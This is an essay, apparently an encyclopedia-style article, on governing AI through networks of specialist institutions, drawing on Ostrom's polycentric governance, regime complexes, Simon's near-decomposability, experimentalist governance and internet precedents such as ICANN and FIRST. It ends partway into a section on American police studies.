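# Networks of specialist institutions for governing AI

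## What the model proposes

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a network of specialist institutions instead of a single regulator. One institution tests models, another writes standards, and others assess the science, collect incident reports or enforce rules. They share their results, combine them into decisions, and report back when a finding or rule turns out to be wrong. Political scientists developed most of the theory behind this model while studying subjects such as suburban police forces, groundwater, climate policy and the ownership of seeds. Its application to AI is recent, so much of the evidence comes from those older fields.

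A hypothetical case shows why governing AI might require several institutions. A government laboratory tests a newly released model and finds that it can break into a common type of industrial control software with very little human help. The laboratory's staff have the logs and know how often the attack worked and under what conditions, but they have no authority over the developer. They also cannot decide whether the result is bad enough to act on, because a standards body sets that threshold, and the standards body has never had access to the model. A scientific panel can judge how well such laboratory tests predict real-world attacks, which a single test result does little to establish. A regulator can order the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but needs evidence that will survive a challenge in court.

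If the regulator issues an order, incident reports from factories might show six months later that attackers never got the technique to work outside the laboratory, or that they got around the new safeguards in a week. Either way, the laboratory and the standards body need to know, or the next test will repeat the error.

### Polycentric governance and regime complexes

Political scientists call an arrangement of this general kind polycentric governance. In it, several decision-making centres that are formally independent of one another take account of each other's actions in governing a shared problem. The term entered the study of government in 1961, when Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied it to American metropolitan areas, where many local governments of all sizes worked side by side. Critics thought this patchwork chaotic and wanted to merge it into one government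 per region, but the three authors doubted that it was chaotic. Their definition, which Elinor Ostrom (2010) quotes in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, starts from "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". These centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account by competing, by contracting and cooperating, or by using a central mechanism to settle conflicts.

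Mutual adjustment, the second half of the definition, is easy to overlook because it takes longer to observe than the number of decision centres, which a researcher can count from an organisation chart. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, note that analysts often choose their cases by structure. Some scholars, by contrast, call a system polycentric only if it coordinates effectively. It is then pointless to ask whether polycentric systems coordinate effectively, since they do by definition, so the looser definition is more useful.

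Elinor Ostrom later extended the idea from cities to global problems. In her account, each unit, from a family to an international regime, makes rules within its own domain, while larger units deal with free riders and local tyrants and fund major scientific work. She was writing about climate change, when an enforceable treaty was a long way off and many people were using its absence as a reason to wait. She favored polycentric systems for their "mutual monitoring, learning, and adaptation of better strategies over time", and advocates of a network for AI now expect similar benefits from it.

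The strongest early evidence came from policing. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Ostrom recalled studies in American cities that compared large centralised police departments with smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. The researchers found no case in which the large department did better across several indicators. In 80 metropolitan areas, they also found that departments rarely duplicated services for the same citizens. But areas were more efficient when only a few producers handled radio communication and crime laboratories.

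Ostrom named three mechanisms behind the results of her early metropolitan studies: small and medium-sized cities monitored performance better than large ones, dissatisfied residents could move to another town, and towns could switch contractors. All three are only loosely analogous to AI governance, and the freedom to move may have the opposite effect there. Families who leave a badly run suburb put pressure on it to improve, while developers who move their business to the most lenient regulator put pressure on governments to relax their rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Ostrom's later work on water and fisheries, published in 1990, to argue that distributed governance may suit AI better than a single point of control, but this analogy calls for the same caution.

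Vincent Ostrom thought that polycentric systems work efficiently only under certain conditions, which he restated in *Polycentricity* (1972). The units must match the scale of the problems they handle, they must be able to arrange joint work where it benefits them, and there must be some other procedure for resolving disputes among them. He also conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which independent units adjust to each other. That omission is a problem when the model is applied to AI, because no such system of rules covers all the states and companies involved.

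International lawyers and political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions a regime complex. In 2004 Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Their case was the control of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. Five sets of international arrangements covered it, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the UN biodiversity convention. Different groups had made them in different places, and no rule determined which took precedence in a conflict. For some time they conflicted on the basic question of whether a wild plant's genes belonged to everyone or to the state where it grew.

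Raustiala and Victor inferred from this what to expect of regime complexes in general. Existing rules would constrain new ones. Governments and companies would forum shop, choosing whichever institution was most likely to give the answer they wanted. Contradictions would accumulate at the "joints" between agreements, and negotiators would use broad wording to avoid resolving them, leaving officials to work out the meaning in practice.

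International AI governance already fits the definition. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, list ethics recommendations from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO, a G7 code of conduct, European Union legislation, a Council of Europe convention, and new processes at the UN. These bodies may or may not also govern polycentrically, because institutions can overlap for years without adjusting to one another. The literature does not always distinguish the terms. Gadinger and Scholte (2023), in *Polycentrism*, include "polycentricity" and "regime complex" in a long list of labels that scholars have coined for much the same confusing situation, alongside "assemblage", "patchwork" and "new medievalism".

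### How a network differs from its alternatives

In a hierarchy, one office has final authority. Vincent Ostrom defined a monocentric system as one in which a single decision structure holds the ultimate monopoly on legitimate coercion. In his extreme example, a superior may order one subordinate to destroy another. No member of a network has that power. In the hypothetical case, the regulator can give orders to the developer, but it cannot make the laboratory run a different test or tell the scientific panel what to conclude.

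A market coordinates through prices and purchases. Critics dismissed the 1961 article as a market model. Ostrom rejected the label because economic theory predicts that markets will fail to supply public goods. Protection from a dangerous model is a public good, since nobody can buy a private share of it. Walter Powell's *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990), a study of how firms organise production, identified networks by "reciprocal patterns of communication and exchange". Members of a network deal with each other repeatedly and expect something in return, though they may not put a price on it.

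The hardest distinction to make is between a network and a set of bodies that merely coexist. A better test than membership lists or joint communiqués is whether one body's output changes what another does. If the laboratory publishes its finding but the standards committee keeps its old threshold, the panel does not mention the result and the regulator opens no file, the four institutions are not a network. By this test, a network can start small. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that coordination can begin with domestic arrangements or bilateral agreements, such as those between the United States and Britain, and widen through overlapping coalitions as trust grows.

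Real systems mix these forms. For example, a town can be the customer of a police department that is internally a hierarchy. Vincent Ostrom held that a mainly polycentric system could contain monocentric parts so long as no single group dominated all of its decision-making structures.

### The functions and the bodies that perform them

The most thorough inventory of the functions AI governance needs is *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. It sorts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models, each with its own function. The table pairs each function with one body that performed at least part of it in late 2026.

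| Function | What it involves | An existing body |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishing a shared view of the evidence without prescribing policy | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bringing governments to agree on aims and informal rules | The OECD, through its AI principles |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligning rules and standards across jurisdictions | The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of EU member states |
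| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitoring, verification, licensing, bans | The European AI Office, for general-purpose models |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Early warning and a joint response to crises | The OECD's AI incident monitor, for warning only |
| International joint research | Pooling effort on a common scientific problem | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
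| Distribution of benefits and access | Extending the technology to people and states without it | The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a project of Italy and the UN Development Programme |

Some of these bodies fit their functions only loosely. The incident monitor, for example, collects reports, mostly from the press, but cannot organise a response. The bodies listed for coordination and enforcement, the functions closest to giving orders, belong to the European Union and have authority only over its own market. The bodies listed for the scientific and political functions have much wider membership, because governments are more willing to discuss AI together than to accept orders about it.

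The table has no row for model testing, where the hypothetical case began. *International AI Institutions* treats inspection as part of enforcement and safety research as a kind of joint project. Since it was published, governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Several of these belong to the international network in the table (hereafter the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The institutes' testing falls between two of the review's categories, because a regulator could use the results, but in most countries the institute is not the regulator. The review also covers only international institutions, so it leaves out the national authorities that would have to carry out many of the decisions.

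### Three claims, and four views of them

In its simplest form, the model consists of three claims: the problem can be divided, the results can be recombined, and feedback improves both the parts and the whole.

One reason to divide the work among several institutions is that its functions make conflicting demands. *International AI Institutions* describes a scientific panel like the one on climate as designed to stay out of policy. An enforcement agency cannot do that. Norm-setting bodies gain legitimacy from broad membership but may then agree only on the lowest common denominator, while small clubs of like-minded states move faster. A single organisation would have to choose between these approaches, whereas separate institutions could each use a different one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) instead proposes a division by subject, in which countries would coordinate to prevent catastrophic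 concentrations of power and could experiment on other matters. Division only works if most interactions happen within the parts and few between them, a property called near-decomposability. In the seed case, though, Raustiala and Victor found that events under one agreement kept affecting the others, and they doubted that scholars could even study such regimes one at a time.

Recombination means merging the results of several specialist bodies into one assessment, rule or decision. It needs an interface, which is a set of agreed definitions, formats and thresholds that let one body use another's work. Without one, the laboratory in the hypothetical case reports a success rate, the law refers to serious and foreseeable harm, and someone at the regulator has to guess how the two relate. The contradictions that Raustiala and Victor expected between treaties are a legal form of the same problem.

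Feedback is information about how a finding or rule worked in practice, returned to the body that produced it so that it can revise its work. There is far less evidence than theory on how well this works. Baldwin and colleagues found that most studies of polycentric governance cover two years or less, which is too short to show whether a system learns. Recombination also makes feedback harder, because the cause of a failure is less obvious once several bodies have merged their results into one decision. If attackers defeat the safeguards that the regulator ordered, the test may have been too easy, the threshold too high, the panel too optimistic or the order too weak, and somebody has to find out which before the right body can correct its work.

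There are four views on these claims. Kerry and colleagues favor a distributed network, a "network of networks" without a central authority, which they expect to adapt faster and survive the failure of any one part. Others, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, have proposed one central body for the most powerful systems, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A middle position is to keep the many bodies and add a coordinator that would find gaps and combine results but couldn't give orders. The fourth view is that power matters more than design, so whoever controls the models, chips, money and access to markets will decide what happens under any of these arrangements.

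## How the work is divided, joined and corrected

### Dividing the work

Near-decomposability, the condition for dividing a problem among several bodies, comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by Herbert Simon, an American theorist of administration. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms inside, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within a room nearly even out after several hours, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

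In such a system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run. Over a longer period, the parts affect one another, but only through their overall condition. For example, once the temperature has evened out across the cubicles in each room of a building, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature throughout the building.

Near decomposability is a matter of degree. In the heat example, rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large values in the matrix fall into square blocks along the diagonal. The system is nearly decomposable if every value outside the blocks is below some small number, ε, so fewer systems qualify when ε is smaller. For AI governance, the cubicles would be tasks, the rooms would be organisations, and rᵢⱼ would be how heavily one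 task depends on the results of another, so a good division puts tasks that depend heavily on each other in the same organisation.

Division also protects finished work, which Simon illustrated with two watchmakers. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and both keep having to put down their work to answer the phone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces every time. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one in his hands. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption as either man adds a part, Simon estimated, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch. (An exact calculation gives about two thousand, which would ruin him just as surely.)

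Politics interrupts AI governance in much the same way. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recounts that in January 2025 the incoming Trump administration revoked an executive order that had directed NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidelines for safe AI. A test method would survive such a reversal if foreign laboratories had already adopted it, but a half-negotiated treaty probably would not.

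Governments can divide the work in several ways, and each separates some closely linked tasks. A division by function, as in the hypothetical case of the control software, groups testers in one body and lawyers in another. Each body builds up skill, but every case has to pass between all of them. A division by type of risk would keep a case within one body. Separate bodies for cyberattacks and biological weapons would each have their own testers, threshold-setters and inspectors, but they would need access to the same models and compete for the same engineers. The European Union uses risk in a different sense. Its AI Act, which *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) contrasts with American and Chinese approaches, sorts systems by how much harm they could do and places the heaviest duties on the high-risk ones.

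Dividing the work by sector draws on existing knowledge, since a medical regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would. The US federal government tends to divide it this way. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) describes the US approach as piecemeal and voluntary, with non-binding guidelines for particular sectors. But different sectors may use the same general-purpose model, so a single flaw can affect a hospital, a bank and a power company.

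Simon found a similar exception in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he had to adjust his theory to treat it as a special case. The EU makes a comparable exception for general-purpose models, which it assigns to the European AI Office, while national authorities supervise high-risk systems.

Dividing the work by jurisdiction has a great practical advantage, because each institution has the legal power to give orders in its own territory. But software crosses borders more easily than that power does. Colorado's 2024 AI law set a standard of "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. A company selling one hiring tool in both places would face two different duties.

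Each of these divisions leaves some strong links between the parts, and some links that are usually weak can become strong. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) points to the connections between AI systems and critical infrastructure, and to the danger of cascading failures. Such a connection may carry nothing for years and then spread a failure across several sectors in a day, so an analyst who measured its average traffic beforehand would have classed it as weak, below ε.

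*Simon on complexity* (2013) argues more generally that Simon's account is significantly incomplete, because he was still relying on near-decomposable hierarchies in 1996 and never took up the newer theory of complex adaptive systems. A designer can still use his model to check which links a proposed boundary would cut, but should not assume that the weak ones are safe to ignore.

### Joining the results

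How much coordination the bodies need depends on how they rely on one another. James Thompson, a sociologist at Indiana University, distinguished three kinds of interdependence in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, define each kind by how work flows between units. In pooled interdependence, no work passes between units, and each makes its own contribution to the whole. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. In reciprocal interdependence, a unit's output comes back to it as input after passing through other units.

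*The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) explains that pooled work needs only rules and procedures, sequential work needs plans and schedules, and reciprocal work needs feedback or mutual adjustment. The table applies these categories to AI governance.

| Interdependence | Example in AI governance | Coordination it needs |
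|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Several countries file incident reports in one database | A common form and rules for filling it in |
| Sequential | A laboratory's test result becomes a regulator's evidence | A schedule, and a committee for whatever the schedule leaves open |
| Reciprocal | A laboratory breaks a safeguard, the developer repairs it, and the laboratory attacks the repaired version | Constant adjustment, preferably in a joint team |

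According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols 2019), Thompson expected organisations to group reciprocally dependent tasks first, then sequential ones, and only then tasks that are merely alike. Dividing AI governance by function reverses this order by grouping similar tasks first. Designing a test and setting its threshold are reciprocal tasks, because the threshold has to be something the test can measure and the test has to be precise near the threshold. By Thompson's reasoning, one body should do both, but in the hypothetical case a laboratory designs the test and a standards body sets the threshold.

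Nobody in a network can solve this by moving people into the same department, as a company's managers could, so its members have to use the arrangements that Thompson expected between departments: task forces for reciprocal work, committees for sequential work, and liaison posts for rules that apply across several groups.

The right device may also change over time. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, a study of product development in nine circuit-board and four aircraft-tubing operations, contrasts ongoing production, where coordination is fairly stable, with development projects, where it typically changes as the project advances. A new AI test might likewise need a joint team at first and later only a form and a schedule. But this requires the work to become stable. Raveendran and colleagues point out that classic theories of organisation assumed that managers understood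 the work before it began, whereas in many workplaces people now discover how their tasks depend on each other only while doing them. AI testers are often in that position, because each new model may have abilities that nobody has designed a test for.

Victor and Blackburn had a different complaint about Thompson's scheme: it ranks the three kinds of interdependence but doesn't measure them. Nobody can say, for example, whether three pooled relationships amount to more or less than one reciprocal relationship. They proposed an index of how far one unit depends on another:

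D = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

F is the share of the unit's outcomes that the other unit controls outright, B the share that depends on the two matching their actions, and R the share that the unit controls by itself. These "shares" are scores for how much is at stake. The index runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence.

Their example is a sales manager and a credit manager who must both decide on a customer's order. Each has 6 points at stake in their own decision and 3 in the other's, so D is 9/45, or 0.2, for both. If the customer is reliable, both want to approve the order. If the customer is a doubtful payer, the sales manager wants to approve it and the credit manager wants to refuse. D is 0.2 whether or not they disagree, so the degree of interdependence can't predict conflict. Similarly, a laboratory and a developer may pass a model back and forth in the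 same way whether or not the developer wants its weaknesses found. If the developer wants them found, a joint team may be enough. Otherwise the laboratory will need a legal right of access.

All these arrangements depend on one body giving another enough information to act on its work. In Simon's building, one thermometer reading per room was enough, but a regulator needs more than a bare test result. If the laboratory reports that a model broke into the control software in 12 of 40 attempts, the regulator also has to know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and human help it had, and what counted as breaking in.

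The threshold must be specified just as carefully. Twelve out of 40 is 30%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. If the standards body sets the limit at 25%, it must also specify whether the best estimate has to exceed the limit or the whole range does. The interface should distinguish a model that passed from one that nobody tested, and give the date or new release at which a result expires. It must also name the person to notify if the result turns out to be wrong.

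*Aiming for AI Interoperability* distinguishes technical interoperability, in which systems can connect and exchange data, from regulatory interoperability, in which rules are deliberately made consistent. A network needs both, because two agencies can exchange files and still mean different things by the words in them. By January 2025, about 13 US states had issued executive orders on their own governments' use of AI, but the orders did not define AI consistently. One lesson the paper draws from fields such as nanotechnology and telecommunications is to agree on definitions and measurements early.

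### Correcting the results

The fullest account of correction comes from work on experimentalist governance, which Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define as a loop of four steps. Applied to the hypothetical case, it would run as follows:

1. Central and local bodies, with outsiders who have a stake in the matter, agree on provisional goals and ways of measuring progress. Governments might agree that no widely available model should let an unskilled attacker disrupt a factory, and measure this by the success rate in a common test.
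2. Local bodies choose their own means. One regulator requires stronger safeguards, while another makes developers check who their customers are.
3. In return for this freedom, the local bodies report regularly and submit to a peer review that compares their results with those of bodies that tried something else.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and their own procedures. If attacks on factories continue while test scores improve, they replace the test. If attackers have moved on to water utilities, they widen the goal.

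For step 4, the participants need to know which part of the system went wrong. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who learns only whether the door opens has to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500 tries on average.

Regulators who know only whether attacks are still happening can't tell which body's work needs correcting. They would do much better with a separate signal for each body: whether laboratory results match attacks in the field, whether the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and whether developers carry out the orders they are given. Even then, regulators couldn't correct each body's work in isolation, because the correct threshold depends on which test is used.

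Sabel and Zeitlin expected experimentalism to suit problems where people discover what works only by trying, and where no one is powerful enough to impose a solution. Both conditions describe AI well. Having many institutions is not enough, though. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2013) classify continual revision with monitoring and peer review as a mode of global governance distinct from both comprehensive treaty regimes and regime complexes.

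Forestry offers evidence that correction can happen without a central authority. Governments failed to negotiate a forest convention, and in the early 1990s private groups created the Forest Stewardship Council to certify sustainable timber, followed by rival schemes led by businesses. Sabel and Zeitlin report that retailers, government purchasing agencies and industry associations then compared the schemes in public. The industry schemes raised their standards and the Council made its certification cheaper and more practical, although the schemes still differed on key issues. In food safety, a similar comparison led seven large retailers to accept four private standards as equivalent.

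The retailers and purchasing agencies could act on such comparisons because they were also customers. Few buyers of AI have similar influence over its regulators. Sabel and Zeitlin chose their cases to illustrate how experimentalist regimes start, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the loop works. They acknowledged that several of the regimes were too new for anyone to know how well they would function.

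In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that experimentalism describes AI regulation better than the "Brussels effect" that many supporters of the EU's AI Act expect. In a Brussels effect, companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules because the European market is so large. Crum thinks that AI is too uncertain for any one jurisdiction to have found the right rules and that the Act itself is procedural and open-ended, and so expects regulators to watch each other's results and copy selectively. Crum based this forecast on the nature of AI and the text of the law, before there was much enforcement to observe.

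Crum's version also lacks the original loop's condition on local freedom. For Sabel and Zeitlin, local units keep their freedom only if they report and accept peer review, which implies that someone can take it away. The same is true of the "rolling-rule regime" that Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen proposed for pollution control in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, where public authorities use reports from local units to reset the minimum standards. No one can impose such a condition on the United States or China. They may learn from others' results while keeping their own failures private, which would bias the evidence available to everyone else.

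It may also fail to start. Sabel and Zeitlin warn that participants with very different outlooks may never agree on common goals, and that one powerful player can block a solution even if it can't impose its own. Crum notes that all the EU's member states and China supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement contained broad aims, which are usually easier to agree on than a common test or a duty to report.

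### An illustrative network of ten bodies

An invented example shows how the costs and benefits of a network add up. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose ten bodies oversee AI models. If every pair has its own agreement on definitions, formats and confidentiality, they need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 agreements. If each body has one agreement with a separate hub instead, they need only 10. For 20 bodies, the figures are 190 and 20. The hub can coordinate the bodies without having authority over them, which political scientists call orchestration, but it adds a step between any two of them.

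Each hand-off loses some information. If each one preserves 90% of what the next body needs, a direct link delivers 90% and a link through the hub delivers 0.9², or 81%. If a finding goes from the laboratory's staff to its management, a standards committee, a scientific panel, a ministry and finally the regulator, it passes through five hand-offs, and only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, arrives. The missing 41% is unlikely to be random, because people who write summaries tend to keep the headline figure and cut the test conditions. Giving the regulator access to the laboratory's original file would avoid much of the loss.

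Duplicating work helps catch errors. Suppose three of the bodies test the same model and each finds 70% of its faults. If their misses are independent, all three overlook a given fault with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so together they find 97.3%. If they all miss the same faults, together they still find only 70%.

Partial overlap also removes most of the gain. Suppose a fifth of the faults are invisible to all three methods, while each laboratory still finds 70% of the total and their other misses are independent. Together they find just under 80%, and adding more laboratories of the same kind would not raise the total above 80%. Laboratories that agree on methods tend to miss the same faults, so they should report results in the same format, but it is better if they look for faults in different ways.

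The network can also miss a danger even when every body does its job perfectly. Suppose an attack on an industrial plant has three stages: finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and avoiding detection once inside. Without AI, one attacker in ten gets through each stage, so one in 1,000 completes all three. Three AI products then come onto the market, each helping with a different stage. A different body tests each product and acts only if the product at least triples the share of attackers who get through that stage.

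Each product raises the share from 10% to 25%. This 2.5-fold increase doesn't exceed any body's threshold, so all three products pass. But the probability that an attacker who uses all three will complete an attack rises from 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, to 0.25³, or about 16 in 1,000.

The network can work out the combined increase only if each body reports its product's factor of 2.5, not just that the product passed, and someone has the task of multiplying the factors. If the bodies exchanged no information, each would have to act at a factor of about 1.44, the cube root of three, to keep the combined increase below threefold. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* recommends calibrating risk thresholds to trigger timely responses, but thresholds that low would also stop many products that no attacker would combine.

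## The case for a distributed network

People who favor a distributed network argue that no one knows much about an AI model when it is released. Kerry and colleagues point out that developers did not foresee how well large language models would write code. A model can also gain abilities later, when other companies train it further on their own data, so someone has to keep monitoring it wherever people use it. Kerry and colleagues doubted that any one government or body could do this, and in February 2025 they called efforts to consolidate AI governance premature.

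### A network of networks

Supporters of a distributed network take the internet as their model. Data can take many routes between two computers, so a broken cable rarely cuts anyone off. They want the same redundancy in AI governance, so that if a veto or a slow bureaucracy stops work in one forum, governments can continue it in another.

Different problems also need different members. Kerry and colleagues expect coalitions to start with the states whose agreement matters most and expand outward. For limits on military AI, those states are the United States and China. Extending AI to poorer countries takes a far larger group, including development banks, aid programmes and companies, with the UN as an organiser. Governments already choose which agreements to join. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, but not the Seoul declaration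 that followed.

Some of these forums will do the same work twice. Kerry's group accept this and regard the duplicates as natural experiments, of which some will succeed, some survive and some fail. But somebody needs to compare the results, and they don't give anyone that job. Duplication also confuses companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, which cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, says companies no longer know which principles and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check that they have followed them.

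The group also cite Metcalfe's law, which relates the power of a network to the square of the number of points it connects. Information should therefore spread faster as more bodies join. But the number of agreements between them can grow just as fast unless they share formats or a hub.

### How a code of conduct spread from the G7

Kerry and colleagues' main example begins in 2016, when Japan proposed that the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, study "networked AI". The G7 passed the project to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in 2019. Forty-four countries adopted them, and the G20 based a declaration on them. Meanwhile, Canada and France had used their G7 presidencies to start the Global Partnership on AI, whose working groups of experts and officials were to help put the principles into practice. It opened in 2020 with 15 members, grew to 29, and in 2024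 combined its work with the OECD's.

A second round started after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Japan, which was again chairing the G7, launched the Hiroshima AI Process. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from the leading developers, and the G7 used these as the basis for a code of conduct, which it adopted in late 2023. A "Friends Group" formed to support the code and included 49 governments from outside the G7 by early 2025. The OECD then built a system for companies to report on how they were applying the code.

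This was fast by diplomatic standards, and it passes the test of a real network because each body's output changed what the next one did. It is weaker evidence that independent centres can govern together. Every G7 member also belongs to the OECD, so much of the work passed between the same governments. Everything they passed on was voluntary. The work also moved mostly from the G7 to the wider group, and the example includes no case in which the wider group found a fault in the code and the G7 revised it.

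Kerry and colleagues concede that the G7 is narrow and wealthy. They defend it as a starting point because companies develop and deploy AI fastest in its member countries, which gives these governments jurisdiction over the companies and the expertise to assess them. But they say the results need much broader support to be legitimate, especially among poorer countries.

### Building capacity first

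Konstantinos Komaitis, a former senior director at the Internet Society, is more concerned with what the network would connect. In September 2026, more than 30 countries signed a call led by Finland and Norway for stronger controls on the most advanced models. The call also raised the idea of a new international institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) endorsed its demands for testing and incident reporting but was wary of the institution. Too few organisations outside the companies can test an advanced model, so governments may come to depend on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A new institution would not by itself increase the number of people able to do the testing.

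The proposal is to build that expertise in many places and then connect it. Not every country would need a laboratory for the most advanced models, but each should be able to examine how its own people use AI. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a failure in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

Connecting these institutions would take several kinds of agreement. Common standards would make an evaluation in London comparable with one in Nairobi, and secure channels would carry sensitive findings between them. Accreditation would show that an institution has the skill and security to handle an advanced system, and accredited institutions would need a way to get controlled access to the models. Accreditation matters for access because a developer has good reason to turn away a laboratory that might leak its model. Access to closed models is also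 the one thing the institutions can't arrange among themselves, since either the developer has to grant it or a law has to require it.

### The internet as a precedent

Komaitis cites the organisations that look after the internet as evidence that such a system can work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let different networks exchange data. Regional registries allocate numerical addresses in their parts of the world. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates identifiers that must be unique worldwide, such as domain names. None of these bodies runs the internet as a whole, and a university that connects a new network needs something from all three.

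This division of labour developed gradually, and partly from above. ICANN began with a board appointed by a US government agency, which then largely left ICANN alone. The US government later decided to end that relationship, and a new scheme made the board accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". Cameron Kerry worked on that change, first as an official and then as a lawyer. Kerry and colleagues present the result as proof that self-organised governance can last, but it also depended on a powerful state choosing to give up control.

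The second precedent is a closer match for AI safety. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was disorganised. This led to the creation of the CERT Coordination Center, but it never became a global authority. Companies, governments and universities set up their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave them a way to exchange information and coordinate across borders. Komaitis describes the method as building capability close to where problems occur and then connecting it.

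Komaitis admits that AI has "a far more concentrated architecture" than the internet and doesn't want to copy these bodies exactly. An earlier essay, *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026), puts the contrast much more strongly. Anyone could join or leave the early internet without permission and connect to everyone else through common protocols. The most powerful AI systems are closed, and a few companies control the data, computing power and expertise behind them. The essay adds that monopolies captured much of the internet despite its open design.

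Investment in AI is uneven across countries. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment, compared with $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. They note that, up to the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies could afford to develop the most advanced models. They wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive open model, and they expected AI governance to change if others could build on such models.

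Concentration matters because a public institute that finds a fault in a closed AI model can only report it to the developer, whereas a response team in the 1990s could usually repair its own network. The institute can run any test on an open model without the developer's permission, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

Komaitis argues that concentration makes it more urgent to spread expertise, so that no single actor controls the knowledge needed to govern AI. That is a sound reason to want the network, but the internet's history is no guide to building it, because the internet's openness came with the technology. Governments would have to impose or pay for the remedies in Komaitis's earlier essay, such as interoperability mandates, enforceable rules on access to data and public money for non-profit research.

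Cooperation was also easier for the internet's network operators than it is for AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two network operators each gain 3 if they use the same protocol and nothing if they don't. Once they share a protocol, neither gains by switching alone, so no one has to enforce the standard. Now suppose that two AI developers each gain 3 if both delay a release for safety tests, and 2 if neither does. If only one delays, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each developer then does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both tested.

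Some of what an AI network needs resembles the protocols, because a laboratory that insists on its own format for test results mainly makes them harder for others to use. Limits on what developers may release look more like the second case, unless customers, courts or regulators penalize developers that skip the tests.

Incident reports fall somewhere in between. A bank that reports a worm is a victim looking for help, and warning others does it fairly little harm, whereas an AI developer that reports dangerous behaviour by its own model is reporting a defect in its product. FIRST is therefore a better guide to how companies might share news of outside attacks than of their own mistakes.

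The results were mixed even on the internet. Kerry and colleagues concede that its network effects magnified the spread of harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy later. AI also raises a much wider range of public questions than data exchange does, so they think policymakers must play a larger part. In *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*, Komaitis (2026) recalls the early hope that politics, like friction, "would be engineered away".

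Kerry and colleagues also concede that differences between countries' rules can encourage forum shopping and a race to the bottom. Part of their answer is mutual recognition, in which one AI safety institute accepts another's work instead of repeating it. This saves effort, but it prevents forum shopping only if the institutes are about equally strict. Otherwise, a developer can take its model to the most lenient institute and use the result everywhere.

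### What the police studies measured

The best measurements of how a network of this kind performs come from American policing, where Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected them to settle a very similar argument. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, national commissions wanted to merge small police forces into large ones. One commission recommended abolishing every department with fewer than ten full-time officers. In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, Ostrom objected that a presidential task force had supported its case with little more than lists of departments and their staff numbers.

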